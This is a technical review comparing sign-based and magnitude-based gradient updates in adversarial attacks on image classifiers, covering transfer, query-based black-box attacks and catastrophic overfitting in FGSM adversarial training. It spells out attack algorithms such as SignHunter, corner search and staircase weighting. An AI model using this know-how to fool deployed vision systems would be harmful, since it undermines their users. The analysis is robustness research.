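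*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) tests how reliable the local gradient is with a different cosine, the one between the FGSM perturbation and the perturbation that ten steps of PGD produce. PGD comes closer to the perturbation with the highest loss, so a low cosine means that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to where the loss is high, even if following it helps at first. The raw gradient at that image is no better a guide to distant parts of the loss than its sign is, and staying close to it helps only to the extent that it points toward high loss.

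Gradient lengths also differ between attack paths. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. As an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, this factor grows fiftyfold. The attack in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) re-estimates the gradient's length only occasionally, because it usually does not change very fast, but that observation only covers neighbouring iterations of a single attack. Unequal gradient lengths probably don't reverse the argument, because the attack that gets ahead has larger gradients, which widen its lead whichever update it uses.

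If the argument is right, non-sign updates should reach a higher final loss on the source model than sign updates. Attack success rates are a poor test of this, because both kinds of update fool the source model almost every time.

### Clipping

For steps that clipping does change, Cheng and colleagues argue in words that entries within the limit keep their correct proportions and only the clipped entries lose them. They call such a step partially distorted and the sign step fully distorted, and expect the clipped raw step to lie closer to the gradient than the sign step does. They conclude that its length multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the gradient is also larger.

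That last step does not follow, because their reasoning concerns only the cosine. Clipping also shortens the step, and in the two-entry example the shortening outweighs the benefit of the better angle. They call the comparison complicated and acknowledge that heavy clipping weakens their equal-length update.

How much this gap matters depends on how often clipping happens. If the entries were Gaussian and the gradient never changed, about 32% of entries would exceed the limit at the tenth step of the equal-length update. Cheng and colleagues measured 0.8% without momentum and 15% with it. Clipping is therefore a small problem for the version without momentum, although it affects the entries with the largest accumulated changes.

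The shorter perturbation is a bigger problem with momentum. Using the raw gradient raises the cosine from 0.64 to 0.82, but it also shortens the perturbation, so the product of cosine and length is 29.4, compared with 29.5 for the sign. This product is only a rough guide, since the cosine describes single steps and the length describes their sum, but it agrees with the paper's finding that this version brings no noticeable improvement over MI-FGSM against normally trained models.

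### Too few directions

Yuan and colleagues argue that a sign step in two dimensions can take only eight directions, which is too few to follow the gradient accurately. In practice the step is usually limited to the four diagonals, because a step along an axis requires a gradient entry of exactly zero. Even the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸) produces a diagonal step.

The sign vector fits the gradient less closely as the dimension grows, even though there are more diagonals to choose from. For Gaussian gradients, the average cosine between the two is 0.90 in two dimensions and 0.80 in very many. The poor fit is therefore not due to a shortage of directions. There are 2ᴰ diagonals in D dimensions, and for a 299 by 299 colour image that number has more than 80,000 digits.

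Repeated steps also allow a finer set of perturbations. After ten sign steps of size α, an entry whose gradient is never zero can be at any of 11 positions between −10α and 10α. In two dimensions, there are 121 possible end points.

A better version of the objection concerns step size. Yuan and colleagues illustrate their method with a loss whose peak lies inside the allowed region. The sign attack takes steps of fixed size and misses the peak, while the raw gradient attack takes smaller steps as it gets close. Cheng and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which I-FGSM moves back and forth around the peak.

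In these pictures the per-pixel limit does not prevent the attack from reaching the best point, so the optimality proof does not apply. A smooth loss is flat at its peak, so an update that multiplies the raw gradient by a constant uses magnitude information to take smaller steps there. The equal-length update of Cheng and colleagues does not benefit from this, because its steps have a fixed Euclidean length and can also overshoot. A sign attack could also settle near the peak if α shrank over time. The pictures therefore support adapting the step size more than keeping the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

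### Getting closer to the target's gradient

Zhang and colleagues reason that if different models have similar decision boundaries, the source model's gradient should lie fairly close to the target model's. They draw an example in which taking the sign turns the step away from both gradients, while a step that keeps some of the magnitudes lies closer to both. They expect this to matter most in targeted attacks, where the image has to end up in the region of one chosen class rather than anywhere outside the true class.

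The staircase update moves each entry by between almost 0 and almost 2α, depending on how its gradient ranks among the others. At the first iteration, this raised the average cosine similarity between the update and the source gradient from 0.64 to 0.84.

A short calculation shows what to expect on the target. Let c be the cosine between the step and the source gradient g, and ρ the cosine between g and the target's gradient h. The step consists of a part along g and a part perpendicular to it. If n is the direction of the perpendicular part, and ν is the cosine between n and h, then

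$$\cos(\delta, h) = c\,\rho + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;\nu$$

If the perpendicular part does not tend to point towards or away from h, then ν averages zero and the cosine with the target's gradient is cρ. Raising c from 0.64 to 0.84 should then raise this cosine by 31%, however similar the two models are.

Zhang and colleagues also measured this on held-out target models and report an average rise of 37.8%. This is close to the prediction and is direct evidence that their update brings the step nearer to the target's gradient. The two measurements used different set-ups, so the difference of six or seven points between them may not be meaningful. A relative rise also does not show how close the step gets, because rises from 0.05 to 0.069 and from 0.5 to 0.69 are both about 38%.

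The comparison still uses Euclidean angles, but the first-order gain on the target also depends on the step's length. The staircase weights make a step about 15% longer than a sign step with the same α. If the 37.8% applies to a single unclipped step, that step gains about 59% more on the target than the sign step does. But its largest entries move by almost 2α, and a sign step of size 2α would gain 100% more than one of size α. After several iterations, the limit on the total perturbation also cuts back the entries that moved furthest.

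Zhang and colleagues warn against raising the cosine to 1. They argue that the target is similar but not identical to the source, so following the source gradient exactly would overfit to the source. In the formula above, a cosine below 1 is better only if ν is positive, that is, if the part of the step perpendicular to the source gradient points partly along the target's gradient. With ρ = 0.10 and ν = 0.05, for example, the best value of c is 0.89.

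The warning that the sign points the wrong way is therefore a further empirical claim, and the change in direction can sometimes help. The part of a sign step perpendicular to the source's gradient increases movement in entries where that gradient is small and reduces it where the gradient is large. This part points partly along the target's gradient if that gradient is spread more evenly over the entries than the source's and the signs mostly match.

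Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that raw gradient updates transfer better. They build on a finding by Wang and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer better when the changes to different pixels interact less. Two changes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For MI-FGSM with its sign replaced by a constant factor γ, Yuan and colleagues derive an average interaction of

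$$A\gamma^2 + 2B\gamma^3, \qquad B \ge 0$$

where A and B depend on the gradient and curvature of the loss. Raw gradients are tiny, so they treat taking the sign as multiplying by a very large γ. The sign attack then has the larger interaction.

This proof compares a short raw gradient step with a very long one, so it does not address the sign operation. Multiplying the gradient by a constant preserves the relative sizes of its entries, which the sign discards. The proof also leaves out clipping, which would cut back most of the long step. Taken literally, it implies that leaving the image unchanged is best, because the interaction is zero when γ is zero. Yuan and colleagues also measured interactions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them clearly smaller for the raw gradient than for MI-FGSM. That result does not depend on the proof, but it is relevant to transfer only because of the correlation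 that Wang and colleagues found.

The argument of Zhang and colleagues is stronger than the others because it does not depend on the raw gradient being the best step on the source model. An attacker can accept a smaller gain on the source model if the gradient entries he moves less are the ones most likely to be wrong, or unimportant, on the target. Whether this improves the attack on the target depends on how informative the size of a source entry is about the same entry in another model.

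## What the size of a gradient entry tells an attacker

Gradient magnitudes could help an attacker raise the source model's loss, predict the target model's gradient, or choose which pixels to leave unchanged. Evidence that they help with one of these is only weak evidence that they help with the others.

### Three uses for magnitude

Magnitudes help raise the source model's loss only if using them produces a higher loss than using signs alone, under the same per-pixel limit and with the same number of gradient computations. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes a similar claim, that equal steps for every entry can slow the attack down. Running both updates on one model and comparing the losses they reach would test this.

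Large entries in the source model's gradient might agree in sign with the target model's entries more often than small ones do, or they might fall on pixels where the target's gradient is also large. Sorting the source entries by size and counting the sign agreements in each group would test the first possibility directly. The rise in cosine that Zhang and colleagues measured on held-out models comes closest to this test, but it combines the two effects.

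Leaving a pixel unchanged makes sense if changing it has a drawback. Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient*, worry that the noise from a sign attack becomes visible when accuracy falls a lot. *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (2018) uses the gradient to constrain the perturbation, and reports more successes with less distortion than the attack of Carlini and Wagner. Both papers address total distortion, which a per-pixel limit does not cap. Under that limit, skipping a pixel helps the attacker only if the sign of its gradient entry is likely to be wrong. The relevant experiment is to set the small entries to zero and measure the effect on the attack.

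### How many correct signs an attack needs

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much of the sign vector FGSM needs. They gave the correct sign to some entries, chosen either at random or by largest magnitude, and random signs to the rest. They then took one step with ε = 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 brightness levels. When a random 20% of entries were given the correct sign, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

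Half of the other 80% of signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. On a linear loss, the random signs' effects cancel out on average, leaving 20% of FGSM's first-order gain. FGSM with all signs correct would achieve the same gain at ε = 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that an ε about that small halves a normal network's accuracy. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these networks are fragile than that little of the gradient matters.

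In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, counting only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Using the correct signs for the largest 30% of gradient entries was enough to fool the models on about 70% of these images.

Here magnitude is useful for ranking the signs by how much they add to the first-order gain. The largest 30% of entries provide 58% of that gain if the entries are Gaussian and 66% if they follow a Laplace distribution, while a random 30% provides only 30%. An attacker who has to find each sign separately should start with the large entries. But a white-box attacker gets every sign from one gradient computation, and the other 70% of entries add the remaining 34% to 42% of the gain. These experiments also moved every pixel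 by the full ε, so they did not test a non-sign update.

### Attacks that estimate only signs

Some attackers do have to pay for signs. In a query attack, the attacker can send images to the target and see the loss, but not the gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly designed an attack for this setting, SignHunter, that never estimates magnitudes:

1. Start with a random vector of +1s and −1s, and measure the loss at the image plus ε times that vector.
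2. Flip every sign, and keep the change if the loss rises.
3. Do the same for each half of the vector, then each quarter, and so on down to single entries.

If the loss is close to linear, a full pass recovers the sign of every gradient entry and matches FGSM. The pass takes at least two queries per entry, or more than half a million for a 299 by 299 colour image, but the attack usually succeeds much earlier. Magnitudes still influence the search, because flipping the signs in a block changes the loss by a sum in which large entries count more than small ones.

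Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with three attacks that estimate the gradient. NES measures how the loss changes along random directions. ZO-SignSGD takes the sign of a similar estimate. Bandits, by Ilyas and colleagues, carries its estimate over from step to step and gives neighbouring pixels the same value. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images on which each attack failed within 10,000 queries.

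| Limit | Images | SignHunter | Bandits | NES | ZO-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel | MNIST | 0 | 68 | 63 | 63 |
| Per-pixel | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 95 | 37 | 37 |
| Per-pixel | ImageNet | 2 | 7 | 26 | 23 |
| Euclidean | MNIST | 4 | 59 | 63 | 75 |
| Euclidean | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 39 | 67 | 80 |
| Euclidean | ImageNet | 23 | 11 | 42 | 52 |

The per-pixel rows probably do not compare sign steps with raw gradient steps. Under a per-pixel limit, Ilyas and colleagues take the sign of the estimated gradient before each step, and the nearly equal results for NES and ZO-SignSGD suggest that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly did the same. If so, SignHunter does better because it uses no queries to estimate magnitudes, which the other attacks estimate and then discard.

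Some of its lead may also come from poor tuning of the other attacks, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned on an artificial loss function. Their version of Bandits succeeded on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) got a 38.6% success rate from Bandits with a smaller ε, against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which should be harder to fool.

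Under a Euclidean limit, a step along the raw gradient increases a linear approximation of the loss the most. NES's failure rate under this limit is 10 to 13 percentage points lower than ZO-SignSGD's, and SignHunter also does worse than Bandits on ImageNet. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly explain that changing every pixel equally under a Euclidean limit leaves only a small change for each. A limit of 3 on a 28 by 28 digit allows about 0.1 per pixel, compared with 0.3 under their per-pixel limit. NES's advantage need not mean that its estimated magnitudes are accurate, because taking the sign of any vector with Gaussian entries loses about a fifth of the gain available under a Euclidean limit.

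SignHunter also did well against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model when each pixel could change by at most 8 levels. It reduced accuracy to 47.2% with 5,000 queries, while PGD reduced it to 45.7% with 200 gradient computations.

### Searching only the corners

Moon and colleagues restricted the attack further by requiring every entry of the final perturbation to be +ε or −ε. They had run PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most entries of the perturbation were at one of these limits, which put the perturbation close to a corner of the allowed box. Results on ImageNet were similar.

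Their attack searches for a good corner using only loss values. It sets blocks of pixels to +ε as long as this raises the loss, switches blocks back to −ε where that helps, then splits the blocks into quarters and repeats. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8, this search fooled the adversarially trained network on 48.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for 20 steps of white-box PGD. The search was not more efficient than PGD, since it was allowed up to 20,000 queries per image, but the result shows that an attacker who uses only corners loses little or nothing compared with PGD on this network.

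On a normally trained ImageNet network, the corner search did worse than PGD, especially at small budgets:

| ε (0-to-1 scale) | White-box PGD, success rate (%) | Corner search, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 0.03 | 99.9 | 95.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 81.3 |

The cap of 10,000 queries is the more likely cause, since the noise pattern has 196,608 entries and the search could not test them one at a time. The restriction to corners is probably not the cause, because the loss is closer to linear at small ε, which makes corners a better choice.

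A corner search tests where an attack can end but doesn't show which update gets there fastest. A raw gradient attack with large steps and clipping can also end at a corner, and the gradient magnitudes could affect which one. Transfer attacks can stop well short of the corners, as the I-FGSM perturbations in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* apparently did.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The main evidence that enlarging small entries does harm comes from adversarial training. Training on PGD examples makes a network robust, but every PGD step needs another gradient computation. Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation, but it can fail within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM on the training images continues to rise. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the network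 has learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger attacks.

Wong and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020 and proposed starting FGSM from a random point, a method called FGSM-RS. This helps, but training can still collapse if the step size or perturbation budget is too large.

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute the collapse of robustness to the smallest gradient entries. Because the sign function jumps at zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a near-zero entry and switch that pixel's perturbation from one end of the allowed range to the other. Robust networks have sparser gradients, so near-zero entries become more common later in training. In one CIFAR-10 run, both the weights and the FGSM perturbations changed abruptly in the epoch when robustness collapsed.

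Their mathematical argument treats the perturbation as a function of the weights. The derivative of the sign is infinite at zero, which implies a huge weight update close to a local optimum. But the training algorithm holds the perturbation fixed when it updates the weights, so it never computes that derivative. The argument gives a reason to suspect that small entries cause the collapse, but does not prove it. The abrupt changes do not prove it either, since they could be a result of the collapse.

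### Zeroing the small entries

ZeroGrad zeroes the suspect entries, the smallest in each training image's gradient. It then takes the sign of the rest and steps from a random starting point. The step is long enough to push the perturbation to its limit at every remaining entry, and the perturbation keeps its random starting value at the zeroed ones.

Zeroing the 35% of entries with the smallest magnitude should reduce the first-order gain by only about 10% if the entries are Gaussian and 7% if they follow a Laplace distribution.

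Golgooni and colleagues also tested MultiGrad, which ignores the size of gradient entries. It computes the gradient from three random starting points and keeps only the entries with the same sign in all three. The table shows robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and GradAlign is a training penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned.

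| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.1 | 23.8 | 38.7 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.6 | 25.1 | 39.4 |
| MultiGrad | 47.9 | 25.3 | 43.7 |
| GradAlign | 47.6 | 24.5 | 42.1 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4 | 26.7 | 47.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0 | 26.8 | 52.1 |

On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS with a slightly larger step size fell to 0%. Zeroing small entries therefore appears to make one-step training more stable. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the averages come from only two training runs. On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad's lead over FGSM-RS shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.3 points under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

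A smaller perturbation could explain the benefit, since it also makes collapse less likely. Golgooni and colleagues tested this by reducing the FGSM-RS step size until its average perturbation was smaller than that of either new method. Its robust accuracy was then 45.4%, still more than two percentage points below both.

Other results suggest that the harm comes from relying on a single gradient whose signs change easily nearby, rather than from small entries themselves. Small entries are more likely to have such signs, but not all do. On CIFAR-10, zeroing 30% of entries gave 48.0% robust accuracy, but zeroing 50% gave 46.0%, so beyond a certain point the small entries are worth keeping. MultiGrad, which selects entries by stability, beat ZeroGrad by four points on SVHN. GradAlign and PGD training take the sign of every entry, including the smallest, and still avoid collapse.

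### Norms between L2 and L∞

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, shrink small entries instead of removing them. They train on the step that most increases the linearized loss under an Lp limit, which moves each input coordinate in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where gᵢ is its gradient entry. At p = 32, a coordinate whose gradient entry is 100 times smaller than the largest still moves 86% as far as the coordinate with the largest entry.

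Training with a fixed p of 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20% to 40% robust accuracy. Higher values gave more robustness at first, then collapse. Training tolerated p of about 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, but collapsed from p = 16 upwards on CIFAR-100.

Lowering p in these runs also makes the whole perturbation smaller, because Mehouachi and Jabari hold its Lp size at ε. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient were equal, each input value would move by 0.78ε at p = 32, 0.61ε at p = 16 and 0.13ε at p = 4. The smaller perturbations could account for much of both the stability and the lost robustness.

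Their main method chooses p separately for each image, using a measure of how many entries carry most of the gradient:

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This quantity is the number of entries times the squared cosine between the gradient and its sign. It fell sharply when training collapsed. Mehouachi and Jabari conclude that collapse happens when a few entries dominate the gradient but the L∞ step changes every input entry by the same amount. As with the abrupt weight changes, the timing fits this explanation but does not show whether the drop or the collapse came first.

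The method lowers p until the angle between the step and the gradient has shrunk by a chosen fraction, set to 1% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If the gradient entries are Gaussian, the method's formula gives p of about 143 for a 1% reduction and 16 for a 10% reduction. At p = 143, an input coordinate whose gradient entry is 100 times smaller than the largest still moves 97% as far as the coordinate with the largest entry, so the step used on CIFAR-10 is very close to a sign step.

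On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the adaptive method reached 19.8% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%. The best competing method, which adds stronger random noise, reached 17.1%. The figures for competing methods come from another paper, so differences in training could explain a gap of this size. Plain FGSM did not collapse at the two smaller budgets. The adaptive method led it by 28.4% to 25.9% at ε = 4/255, and the two were about level at ε = 2/255, at 37.9% and 38.2%. Shrinking small entries therefore made the largest difference where it prevented collapse, and may also have helped at ε = 4/255.

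### From training to attack

The training results only partly apply to attacks. During training, the weights adapt to the perturbations, so a flaw in the perturbations can build up over many updates. An attacker faces fixed weights, so this feedback does not occur. The PGD attack that exposes the collapse also uses the sign of every gradient entry, including the small ones, and it breaks the network easily. Unstable signs make a single FGSM step a poor training example, but they do not stop an iterated sign attack from succeeding.

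The sign-only attacks are also limited evidence. An image counts as fooled once its predicted class changes, so an attack can succeed nearly every time with far less than the maximum gain. Adversarially trained networks are a better test because attacks on them fail often enough for differences to show. On these networks, SignHunter and the corner search matched sign-based PGD or came close. Neither comparison included a white-box non-sign update, so using magnitudes could still improve on all of these attacks.

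Small gradient entries on the source model often change sign within the allowed box, which is the most useful clue for transfer. Their signs may also match the target's less often. Golgooni and colleagues did not test this, since MultiGrad compares gradients of one model at different points. Even if this is true, lower agreement alone does not justify taking smaller steps where entries are small, because when the target loss is linear, a full-size step is usually still better as long as the sign is right more often than not.

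## Updates that rescale or reweight the gradient

The published replacements for the sign mostly change only the last operation of an attack. The attacker prepares a gradient as before, with or without momentum, DI, TI or SI, and then moves the image by

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot u(g_t)\}$$

Here gₜ is the prepared gradient and u is the replacement for the sign. If u is the sign itself, the update is the ordinary attack. The replacements differ in how much of the gradient's magnitude information they pass to the image. For the gradient g = (0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.02) with α = 1, the sign step is (1, 1, 1, −1), and its first-order gain is 1.32.

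### One multiplier for the whole gradient

The simplest replacement for the sign operation multiplies every gradient entry by the same number. This preserves the ratios between entries, so only the size of that number is left to choose.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* proposes two answers. The first, FGNM_N, gives the step the same Euclidean length as the sign step, a choice that comes from the paper's Taylor-expansion argument:

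$$u(g) = \zeta g, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

In the example, the sign vector has length 2 and the gradient has length 0.90, so ζ is 2.22 and the step is (1.78, 0.89, 0.22, −0.04). An entry moves by exactly α if its magnitude equals the root mean square of the whole gradient. Larger entries move further, and in a 299 by 299 colour image a dominant entry could in theory move by as much as 518α before clipping.

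The second version, FGNM_K, drops the requirement of equal length:

1. Compute 1/|gᵢ| for every entry.
2. Sort these values from largest to smallest.
3. Use the K-th value as the multiplier ζ.

The K-th largest value of 1/|gᵢ| belongs to the gradient entry that is K-th smallest in magnitude, so that entry moves by exactly α. Smaller entries move less and larger ones move more. The table shows every possible K for the example gradient, first without a limit and then with each entry capped at 1.

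| K | Multiplier ζ | Step | Step after capping | Gain after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | (40, 20, 5, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.32 |
| 2 | 10 | (8, 4, 1, −0.2) | (1, 1, 1, −0.2) | 1.30 |
| 3 | 2.5 | (2, 1, 0.25, −0.05) | (1, 1, 0.25, −0.05) | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.25 | (1, 0.5, 0.13, −0.03) | (1, 0.5, 0.13, −0.03) | 1.01 |

With the cap in place, K = 1 gives the sign step, and the largest K gives the raw gradient scaled to fit within the cap. Cheng and colleagues use K = 120,000 against normally trained targets and K = 200,000 against adversarially trained ones. Their images have 268,203 entries, so without the cap, 55% of entries would move by more than α at K = 120,000 and 25% at K = 200,000. If the gradient entries were Gaussian, the multiplier would be about 1.7 times that of FGNM_N at the smaller K and slightly below that of FGNM_N at the larger.

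Yuan and colleagues use a factor γ that replaces both α and ζ:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \gamma \cdot \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\}$$

In the simpler version, γ is the same for all images and iterations. They searched for its value on 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and on a separate set of 1,000 images from ImageNet. Because γ is fixed, the step without momentum depends on the scale of the loss. In both FGNM versions, ζ cancels that scale.

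The momentum version divides each new gradient by its L1 norm, as MI-FGSM does, before multiplying the running sum by γ. The division removes the dependence on the loss scale, but it also makes flat and steep regions contribute equally to the sum. This loses an advantage Yuan and colleagues illustrate, that steps shorten by themselves where the loss flattens out near a peak.

Their published values of γ, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 or 0.8 for ImageNet depending on the attack, are hard to reuse. If the absolute values in the gradient of a 299 by 299 RGB image sum to 1, they average 1/268,203. Ten momentum steps with γ = 0.4 can then change pixel values by an average of at most 0.02 brightness levels, even if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The perturbations they measured on ImageNet averaged about 9 levels. Their code probably divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, which would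 make the average absolute value 1.

### A learned multiplier

The best γ varies from image to image, so Yuan and colleagues also train small networks to choose it. They call these networks scaling factor generators. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a training image and pick two classifiers at random from a pool.
2. Compute the gradient of the first classifier's loss at the current image.
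3. Feed the image and this gradient to the generator, which outputs a single number γₜ.
4. Move the image by γₜ times the gradient and clip it.
5. Measure the second classifier's loss on the new image, and adjust the generator's weights to raise that loss.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next generator.

A ten-step attack uses ten generators, one for each step. They have the same layers but separate weights, roughly 86,000 each. Each generator outputs one number for the whole image, so it learns only the step length and the ratios between the gradient's entries stay exact.

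The two classifiers have to be different models. When Yuan and colleagues trained a generator with a single classifier in both roles, the generator produced the highest factors it could. White-box success rose, but transfer fell sharply. A very large factor followed by clipping amounts to a sign step that uses the whole budget, so when the only aim was to raise the source model's loss, training led to an update that discards the ratios. This agrees with the optimality proof for a linear loss, although Yuan and colleagues give no figures for the result.

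### Weights by rank

The staircase method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the sign and multiplies it by a weight. The weight depends only on where an entry ranks among the others:

1. Compute the gradient and sort its absolute values.
2. Divide the entries into K groups of equal size, from the smallest values to the largest.
3. Give every entry in group k the weight (2k − 1)/K.
4. Move each entry by α times its weight, in the direction of its sign.

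With K = 4, the weights are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the example gradient gives (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.25). With K = 1, every weight is 1 and the method is the same as the sign step. Zhang and colleagues use K = 64, so the weights run from 1/64 to 127/64. Each group in a 299 by 299 image then contains about 4,190 entries, which all move by the same amount.

The weights always average 1, so before clipping, the staircase step changes the image by the same total amount as the sign step. It changes pixels with large gradient entries more than the sign step does, and pixels with small entries less.

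The redistribution can have a large effect over a whole attack. Zhang and colleagues run 20 iterations with ε = 16 and α = 0.8. An entry that stays in the top group with an unchanged sign moves 1.59 levels per iteration and reaches the limit of ε in the eleventh. After all 20 iterations, an entry that stays in the bottom group has moved a quarter of a level, which would be lost when saving the image with 8 bits per pixel.

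Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that the perturbation can still reach the limit. The proof assumes that an entry's weights in successive iterations are independent random draws and that the sign of its gradient never changes. The weights then average 1, so the expected total movement is αT, which equals ε. The proof has little bearing on entries whose gradients are small in every iteration, which are the entries the method is designed to move less.

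Since only rank matters, the method gives every gradient the same spread of weights. The gradient (0.40, 0.39, 0.38, −0.37) also becomes (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.25), although a sign step would be almost exactly parallel to the original gradient. Image gradients are usually far more uneven than this example, so the limitation is mostly theoretical.

### Standardised logarithms

*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, by Han, Liu and colleagues, replaces the sign with a smooth function of the logarithm:

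$$u(g) = c \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of log₂|g| over all entries. For the example gradient, the calculation goes like this:

1. The logarithms of the absolute values are −0.32, −1.32, −3.32 and −5.64.
2. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives 1.14, 0.65, −0.33 and −1.47.
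3. The function σ maps these to 0.76, 0.66, 0.42 and 0.19.
4. Multiplying by c = 2 and restoring the signs gives (1.52, 1.32, 0.84, −0.37).

Most gradient entries lie close to zero, and the logarithm spreads them out. It turns 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 into −3, −2 and −1, so equal ratios become equal distances. The function σ then keeps every movement between 0 and cα.

A little algebra shows what the combination does. Let M be the geometric mean of the absolute values and s the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. The size of the movement is then

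$$|u(g_i)| = c \cdot \frac{|g_i|^{1/s}}{|g_i|^{1/s} + M^{1/s}}$$

The base of the logarithm cancels, so choosing base 2 has no effect. With c = 2, an entry at the geometric mean moves by exactly α. The movement levels off towards 2α for entries well above the geometric mean, much as with the staircase. For entries well below it, the movement is proportional to a power of the gradient entry. That power is 0.9 when the entries are Gaussian, so these small entries move almost in proportion to the raw gradient.

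Han and colleagues say that the step (1.46, 0.54) for their example gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸) maintains the relative magnitudes, but it preserves only their order. Two unequal numbers always have standardised values of +1 and −1, so every gradient with two unequal positive entries gives 1.46 for the larger and 0.54 for the smaller. The gradient (0.8, 0.79), for example, also becomes (1.46, 0.54). This rescaled step is 24° away from the gradient, while the sign step is within half a degree of it.

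The method therefore uses only rank when there are two entries, but with more entries, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter. Changing the third entry of the example from 0.1 to 0.3 would change every entry of the rescaled step but leave the staircase step unchanged.

A 2022 version of *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* prints a different formula:

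$$u(g) = \ln\left(1 + \mathrm{minmax}(-\log_2|g|)\right)$$

where minmax shifts and scales the values so that they run from 0 to 1. This formula has no sign factor, and the minus sign inside it reverses the ranking. The example gradient would become (0, 0.17, 0.45, 0.69). The entry with the largest gradient would not move at all, and the one with the smallest would move the most, in the wrong direction. The first-order gain would be 0.10. An attack built on this would hardly work, so the formula is probably a misprint of whatever the code computed. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should use the 2023 formula.

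### The tanh update

In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed replacing the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. They wanted perturbations that were harder to see as well as transferable. They objected that the sign turns small gradient values into full-sized changes. Tanh is close to the sign for large inputs and to y = x for small ones, so they expected it to keep small values small.

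Their attack, AI-FGTM, also replaces momentum with a variant of Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks. For each entry it keeps a running sum of gradients and a running sum of squared gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \mu_1 g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \mu_2 g_t^2$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha_t \cdot \tanh\!\left(\lambda \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \delta}\right)\right\}$$

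The constant δ = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Yuan and colleagues, who use AI-FGTM as a baseline, list its settings as λ = 1.3, μ₁ = 1.5 and μ₂ = 1.9. The step size αₜ grows during the attack, and the step sizes add up to ε. With ε = 16, ten iterations and the listed decay rates of 0.9 and 0.99, αₜ rises from 0.9 to 1.9 levels.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise names the smaller perturbation as the advantage of tanh. But the argument about small gradient values does not carry over to the full method, because tanh does not receive the gradient. It receives the ratio of m to √v, and in the first iteration that ratio is

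$$\frac{\mu_1 g}{\sqrt{\mu_2 g^2}} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.9}}\,\mathrm{sign}(g) = 1.09 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Every entry has the same ratio, except entries so small that δ matters. The first step of AI-FGTM is therefore a sign step in which every entry moves by 0.89α₀. If α₀ = 1, the step for the example gradient is (0.89, 0.89, 0.89, −0.89).

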